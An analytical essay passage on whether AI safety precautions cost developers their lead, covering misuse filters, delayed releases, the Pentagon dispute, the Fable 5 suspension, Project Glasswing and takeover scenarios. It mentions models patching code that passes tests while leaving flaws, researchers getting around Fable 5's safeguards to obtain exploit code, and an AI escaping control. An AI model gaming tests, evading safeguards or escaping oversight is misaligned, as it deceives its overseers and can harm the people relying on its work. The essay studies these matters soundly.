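The most obvious disadvantage of safety work is delay. While a finished model waits for tests, rivals release theirs and win customers who may not switch back. Safeguards also need engineers. In the month before Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set its filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, and expected this to frustrate users. To catch people who got past the filters, it kept customers' data for 30 days, a change that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes as costly with customers.

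Safety work can also make a product better. In 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with human feedback, a technique that safety researchers had helped develop to teach AI systems what people want. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI published the method, though, and every serious developer now uses it, so it no longer gives careful companies an advantage.

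Recruitment may be a more lasting benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably explains only part of that difference, because the company was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value.

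Business customers may pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably and resists attacks. Any such premium is hard to separate from what they pay for ordinary quality, since a company that buys a coding assistant mostly wants it to write good code.

### What Anthropic's misuse filters cost to run

The best-measured precaution is Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons. These small AI models, called classifiers, read the questions and answers and stop an exchange if it looks dangerous. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the first version cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

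A year later, they described a version that added only about 1% to the computation required and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It screens all traffic with a check that uses the main model's internal activity and needs very little computation, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more.

The simple model of research speed that Tadepalli used gives a rough idea of what these figures mean in a race. Suppose a developer uses half its computing power to serve customers and half for research, and can't get any more chips. To serve the same customers with the first version of the filters, it would have to take 23.7% of the computing power away from research. With the same staff, its progress would fall to

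0.763⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 0.89

of its previous speed. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the developer would lose about 1.6 points over a year, or six weeks of progress. That is nearly as much as the typical gap between one record and the next. With the later version, it would lose less than 0.1 points.

The even split is hypothetical, and a developer can save computing power by filtering only its strongest models, so the first version probably used less of Anthropic's computing power than this. Still, the precaution could have decided a close race in 2025, and by 2026 it needed almost no computing power.

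Besides using computing power, safety filters can get in the way of ordinary work. Fable 5's cyber filters covered many more ordinary tasks than the weapons filters did, and even interrupted some outside benchmark tests. As models become capable of more dangerous work, a careful developer may spend less on running each filter but annoy more customers by blocking their work.

### Three models that waited in 2022

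Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, pressed for a public release, but executives refused because the model did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both developers left that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT's release.

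Caution was only part of the reason Google didn't release LaMDA earlier. A chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of search results, and it threatened the advertising that paid for most of Google's business. Google also had a weaker model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and even PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, was far behind GPT-4. Releasing LaMDA earlier would not have given Google a model as good as GPT-4, though it might have given the company useful feedback and a reason to hurry.

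Google therefore lost its chance to be first with a popular chatbot, but its caution probably did not cause it to lose the technical lead. It also lost some important staff. In 2024, it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. Google returned to the top of the index in March 2025, but by then it had changed its approach. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.

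Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release Claude until March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. Amodei has since said that the company feared starting a race and probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

Caution clearly caused this delay, but the size of Anthropic's loss is uncertain. Anthropic had raised only about $700 million by then and might have struggled to serve a product as popular as ChatGPT, though such a product would have attracted investors. The delay also did not prevent a race, which OpenAI started anyway.

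OpenAI spent seven months working on GPT-4 after training it, and said the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for prohibited content. The work did very little harm to OpenAI's position. During those months, the company released ChatGPT with an older model and became the best-known AI company in the world. Microsoft also put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official launch, so some of the public used it early.

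OpenAI could delay GPT-4's release without losing its lead because it was far ahead. Another company took about 18 months from the end of GPT-4's training to match it, and the seven-month delay used up a little over a third of that time. No later record has stood for more than three and a half months, so if a developer waited seven months today, its model would probably be overtaken before release.

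### How Anthropic reached the front

Anthropic did not originally present itself as trying to lead. According to accounts that spread after Claude 3 Opus took the record in early 2024, Amodei had told an early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Anthropic never published such a rule, and people disagree about whether it was a firm promise. For a while, the company's models did not advance the frontier. Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 119.5 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, almost seven points below GPT-4.

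Three years later, Anthropic had the most capable public model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, not on safety spending.

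Investors did not seem to mind the company's caution either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the documents for the company's planned public offering, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The salaries of a few hundred more safety researchers would make little difference to a company with that much cash.

These figures show that a safety-focused company can reach the frontier, but they don't show that Anthropic got there because of its focus on safety. Much of its revenue comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, and better coding models would have attracted them whatever the company's safety record.

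Anthropic also replaced its broad commitment to pause with much narrower ones in February 2026, four months before Fable 5 took the record. The change may have had no effect on Fable 5, but Anthropic had promised less when it led in June than when it trailed a year earlier.

The share documents suggest that Anthropic expects the pressure to continue. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan in them is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that the same process could outrun people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". If both warnings are right, Anthropic can keep its place at the frontier only by doing one of the things that worry it most.

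### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

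On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk a few days later. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that no American company had received this designation before. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

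The $200 million contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

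The California court blocked the full restrictions on March 26 and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An appeals court in Washington had meanwhile refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, calling the financial harm to Anthropic "relatively contained", as MeriTalk reported in April. In September, the Washington court upheld that designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

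Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and the growth rates Nolan reports imply revenue of about $33 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Losing a few billion would hurt a company of that size but would not push it out of the lead, and Anthropic took the record three months after the designation.

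A smaller developer might not have survived the same treatment. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion, and losing a large share of its business customers could have left it unable to pay for its next models. Anthropic refused when it was already rich enough to bear the loss. The case shows that a successful company can sometimes afford costly refusals, but it is weaker evidence on whether a careful company can become successful while making them.

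### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government's order to suspend Fable 5 at first looks like another penalty for a careful company. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, an export control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

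Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude to its cloud customers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

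Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the suspension began, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access the next day.

The suspension resulted more from the model's capability than from Anthropic's caution. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. If anything, better safeguards might have prevented the suspension. Anthropic also kept its lead in capability despite the order. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, it scored 161.1, slightly below Fable 5's 162.5.

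But an order like this works only on closed models, since nobody can recall open weights. A closed developer can therefore suddenly lose business when an open-weight competitor with weaker safeguards would not.

### Careful companies that did not lead

Anthropic gets so much attention partly because it succeeded. Suppose that 20 safety-focused start-ups had each tried to reach the frontier with a 5% chance of success, half the chance of an otherwise similar company that cared less. The probability that at least one of them would succeed is

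1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

One careful company could easily be at the frontier even if a focus on safety halved a company's chances of getting there. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many careful companies had tried and failed, and few people keep track of those.

Safe Superintelligence is the most prominent careful company that has not reached the public frontier. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It planned to build a safe superintelligence as its only product, without pressure to sell anything sooner. Investors gave it about $3 billion in its first year. Gross left for Meta in 2025. As of the start of August 2026, Epoch's data lists no model from the company.

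Safe Superintelligence may have strong models that it has not released, so its absence from the index doesn't prove that it has fallen behind. But a company that avoids commercial pressure also gives up the revenue that keeps its rivals at the frontier, and Safe Superintelligence has no large business to pay for more chips. Anthropic spent more than three times as much on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first year.

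Smaller efforts are even easier to overlook. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on making advanced AI controllable, has no model in the same data. It may have failed to reach the frontier more because of money than caution, but the same is true of most start-ups, whether or not they are careful.

OpenAI lost much of its safety staff and kept its lead. In July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI released its first reasoning models four months later and held the record for most of the next two years.

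This doesn't prove that keeping the promise would have made OpenAI lose the lead. In the research model used above, a developer that gave up 20% of its research computing power and got no useful progress from it would slow down by about 10%. OpenAI was then far enough ahead to stay in front despite such a slowdown, at least for a while. But its later success suggests that neglecting this kind of safety work brings no quick commercial penalty. The main visible harm to OpenAI was that some staff moved to competitors, including Leike, who joined Anthropic.

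### Why Amodei wants rivals to slow down too

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The plan had three steps. The first was to embed evaluators in each company, and Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress in democratic countries, requires the whole industry to take part. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments.

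Anthropic committed to taking only one step alone, and that step takes it little time. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some. Mowshowitz reads the share documents the same way, concluding that Anthropic will not slow down by itself.

The November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. One proposal is for developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If that delayed all of a developer's progress, it would lose between 2.3 and 3.5 ECI points at the recent rate of improvement. That is more than the typical gap between records, so a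 leader that waited alone could expect to lose its place. It could lose less ground by continuing work that didn't need the new model.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the delay in 2022 and the Pentagon dispute. It also contradicts the strongest version of the fourth premise, that a developer loses nothing by being careful. A weaker version has held so far, that a developer with enough money and a good enough model can accept some losses for the sake of care and still lead.

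Critics doubt that the proposals are mainly about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial races but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit on the pace of development could help whichever company is leading when it takes effect. Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, although their companies were at best level with Anthropic at the time. Their support is easier to explain if they too think that slowing down alone would put a developer at a disadvantage.

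A law would remove this disadvantage only if it covered the rivals that matter. If only American developers had to wait 60 to 90 days and Moonshot kept up its pace, a single wait could use up about half to two-thirds of the 4.4-month lead they had over Kimi K3 in July. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls, so that American developers have a large enough lead to slow down without losing it.

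## Whether later, less careful arrivals still matter

A careful developer's lead protects other people only if somebody uses the time well. The objection's fifth premise is that somebody does, so the world can cope with a dangerous capability by the time a careless developer has it. The best test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026 while giving defenders early access. By November, open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Large companies did better with their own products, but a few months did not reduce the risk nearly enough to make later arrivals unimportant.

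### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means a person uses a model to cause harm. Suppose that 100 people a year seriously seek a model's help with an attack, and the leader's safeguards stop 99 of them. If another company then publishes an equally capable model without working safeguards, all 100 can switch to it. Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so misuse comes close to Hirshleifer's strict weakest-link rule.

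The first unguarded model at a given level of capability probably adds the most danger. Later ones can still add to it by being cheaper, easier to run or better at one harmful skill. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far in the attack.

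The danger also depends on whether defence is feasible. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) imagines that biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism while protection remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups could make one, somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, as blackmail or in a war, so a leader's head start would only postpone the disaster.

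Loss of control differs from misuse because the first failure may settle the outcome. If the leader's own AI escapes and becomes powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting the mistake, the second developer's carelessness no longer matters. If the leader keeps its AI under control, a later system that escapes may face stronger AI systems working for people, better security and prepared governments. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for loss of control than for misuse, but only if the leader's AI is safe.

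Even if the leading AI is safe, less careful systems that arrive later may not be contained. Bostrom calls the hope that many AI systems of similar strength would keep a rogue one in check "quite problematic". Systems built from the same design may share the same flaw. Systems may also interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading algorithms did in the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the US stock market. And a balance of power among AI systems might not benefit people, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

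### Defences, shared methods and government action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, describes the goal as containment. At any time, careful developers should together be able to stop careless ones from deploying dangerous systems, or stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. To do this, they have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower theirs, but slowly enough that they don't cause a disaster themselves.

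A developer can use a lead to strengthen defences. AI that finds and repairs security flaws leaves fewer for the next AI to exploit. But the developer usually doesn't own what needs protecting, so software maintainers, hospitals and governments have to do much of the work at their own speed. Biological defences take longer still. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. That is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag.

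A leader could also solve safety problems and share the solutions. This works best when a method improves the product, as training with human feedback did, because other developers then adopt it for their own reasons. Methods that add work or expense spread less reliably. Karnofsky points out that even if safe AI took only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, there might be so many developers that some would not make the extra effort.

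Some safety work may also take longer than the lead allows. Bostrom considers a control method that developers can build and test only once the rest of the AI works, and that takes another six months. In a close race, a team that stopped to do this might lose its lead to a less careful one. The more close competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one is willing to go ahead without the safeguard.

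A third use of a lead is to persuade governments to restrain everyone else. A developer that reaches a dangerous capability first can demonstrate it to officials before it spreads. UK AISI says the jumps in hacking skill it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings to act. But warning people to improve security is much easier than limiting foreign developers. A demonstration can also encourage rivals to pursue the same capability.

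The most ambitious plans to delay superintelligence require far more time than any developer's lead provides. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, to delay superintelligence until 2040. A lead of a few months might help governments begin negotiating such a delay, but they would still need to reach an agreement.

### A position no rival could upset

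A leader could make later arrivals irrelevant by becoming too powerful for anyone to challenge. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom argues that such a gap could be enough if AI progress accelerated sharply, because a project that started slightly later might still be far weaker when the leader reached superintelligence.

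In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is enormous. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A budget of $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's current rate of spending on computing power and infrastructure, would lower that figure to about 250-fold, or somewhat more after allowing for growth in the world economy. No developer has demonstrated a speed-up anywhere near that large.

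Others have argued that gradual progress could produce the same advantage, but *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* admits that a key part of that argument was flawed.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House official argue that even a country with a massive AI lead could not fully impose its will on an enemy able to answer with a devastating nuclear strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that such a lead could weaken this deterrent. Missile defence is uneconomical if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but AI that automated most military research might reverse those costs.

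If a decisive advantage did become possible, trying to get one could itself be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that a country that expected to reach superintelligence three months after its rival might attack the rival's data centres to avoid losing permanently. Even a careful company would be a political danger if it had that much power over everyone else.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

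Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them.

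Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

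Anthropic also wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It expected other companies to build similar models soon. In June, it extended Project Glasswing beyond the original partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By October, it had merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

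These partners could repair their own products. Open-source software is harder to protect because volunteers maintain much of it and other companies build it into products worldwide. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its models flagged suspected flaws, and outside security firms tried to reproduce some of them. The firms reported the real ones privately to the maintainers, giving them time to release a fix before the details became public. Anthropic sent other reports without this check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them.

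### How much defenders fixed

The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from its public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted at the time. The November figures come from the dashboard's latest version (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

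Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. Many of the reports were recent, so the patching rate may improve.

The security company VulnCheck judged the results more harshly, calling them "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind the dashboard, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

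KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, compared the two totals. The 217 include only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of progress. Neither includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own software, so both understate what the whole project achieved. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a reason to be provocative. But even by the larger number, maintainers had not fixed seven out of eight reported flaws.

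Many of the unfixed flaws are probably not very dangerous. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated another six as low severity. But outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws by November, so some serious ones may remain unexamined.

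VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be partly right, but the count can't include flaws that are still secret, and maintainers often have a fix ready before a vulnerability becomes public. A successful defence would also produce a low rate of exploitation.

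The main obstacle is the time people need to check and fix flaws. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it can't check its findings fast enough. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the new version.

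AI has not yet removed this obstacle. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six complex, serious vulnerabilities. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior, and both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. The study covered only six flaws, all difficult, so models may do better on simpler ones. According to Anthropic, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks.

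### Whether a few months were enough

Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could build working attacks on Firefox. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in open-source projects. Defenders had therefore made progress by the time a capable open-weight model arrived, but most repairs were still to come.

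The head start was worth having. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws, so attackers with GLM-5.3 could not use them against people who had updated their browsers. Organisations that own their code, employ security staff and can send automatic updates gained the most. Small open-source projects gained less, as did organisations that install updates slowly.

The objection needs much more than this, because in the earlier invented case the laggards outweighed the leader unless the head start removed about 97% of their risk. Patching may remove a larger share of the risk than of the flaws, since maintainers may fix the worst ones first. But with only 12% of reported flaws patched after seven months, a 97% reduction in risk is very hard to believe. Cyberattack is also a relatively favourable case for defenders, because software companies can send a repair to millions of computers within days, while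 nobody can distribute protection against a new biological virus that quickly.

### If AI speeds up the leader's research

A short lead could be worth more if AI does much of the research. Suppose that AI makes the leader's research five times faster, and that a less careful rival is four months behind. During those four months, the leader can do

5 × 4 = 20 months

of research at the ordinary speed. A lead that looks too short for serious safety work might then be long enough.

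This helps only if safety research speeds up too. Let f be the share of the work, measured by how long it would ordinarily take, that AI can make five times faster. The rest still takes as long as before, perhaps because it depends on human reviewers, laboratory trials or other organisations. In four months, the leader can then finish

4 / ((1 − f) + f/5)

months of ordinary work. If AI speeds up everything, the result is 20 months. If it speeds up 90% of the work, the result is about 14 months, and if it speeds up half, it is less than seven. Glasswing resembles the last case. AI made it much faster to find flaws, but people still had to check, repair and install.

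The leader also has to spend the time on safety. If it instead uses its faster research to build stronger models, it could gain about 23 ECI points in those four months, compared with fewer than five at the recent rate. Its safety researchers would then be working on a much more capable system than the one they started with. Some developers may not want to stop even when they can. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that every developer wishes it could slow down and races only because the others do.

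A rival may also arrive sooner than expected. If a thief steals the leader's model after one month, the leader has had time for only five months of ordinary work, and the thief has the same fast AI researcher. Distillation can shorten the lag too, but by less. If the rival's own AI makes its research two and a half times faster, the rival covers four ordinary months of progress in 1.6 months, and the leader gets eight months of work done, instead of 20, before the rival arrives.

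Secrecy might preserve more of the lead. In slides on openness in AI, Bostrom (2017) suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little, and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. The leading companies have become more secretive since then, but the best open-weight models are still only about half a year behind. Secrecy also makes it harder to share safety methods, so a leader has to decide what others need to know and what would mainly help them catch up.

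Research is moving in the direction of the example, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how much the work sped up overall. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

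Public capability scores show a much smaller acceleration than fivefold. If all progress had become five times faster, the frontier would be rising by about 70 ECI points a year. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, it rose by 11.5 points, of which roughly three may come from Epoch AI refitting the scale. The remaining 8.5 points in five months equal about 20 a year, or roughly one and a half times the earlier rate. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and faster research may take months to produce better models. The 50-fold speed-up in the AI 2027 scenario, reviewed in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, is a forecast of what fully automated research might achieve.

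Even a large speed-up might leave the leader little time for safety work. The example uses the four-month lead over a less careful follower, but if another strong company is closer behind, the leader would lose its place by slowing down for that long. With research five times faster, Anthropic's one-week lead over OpenAI in November would have been equivalent to only five weeks of ordinary work. The leading companies would have to slow down together to use the rest of the four months.
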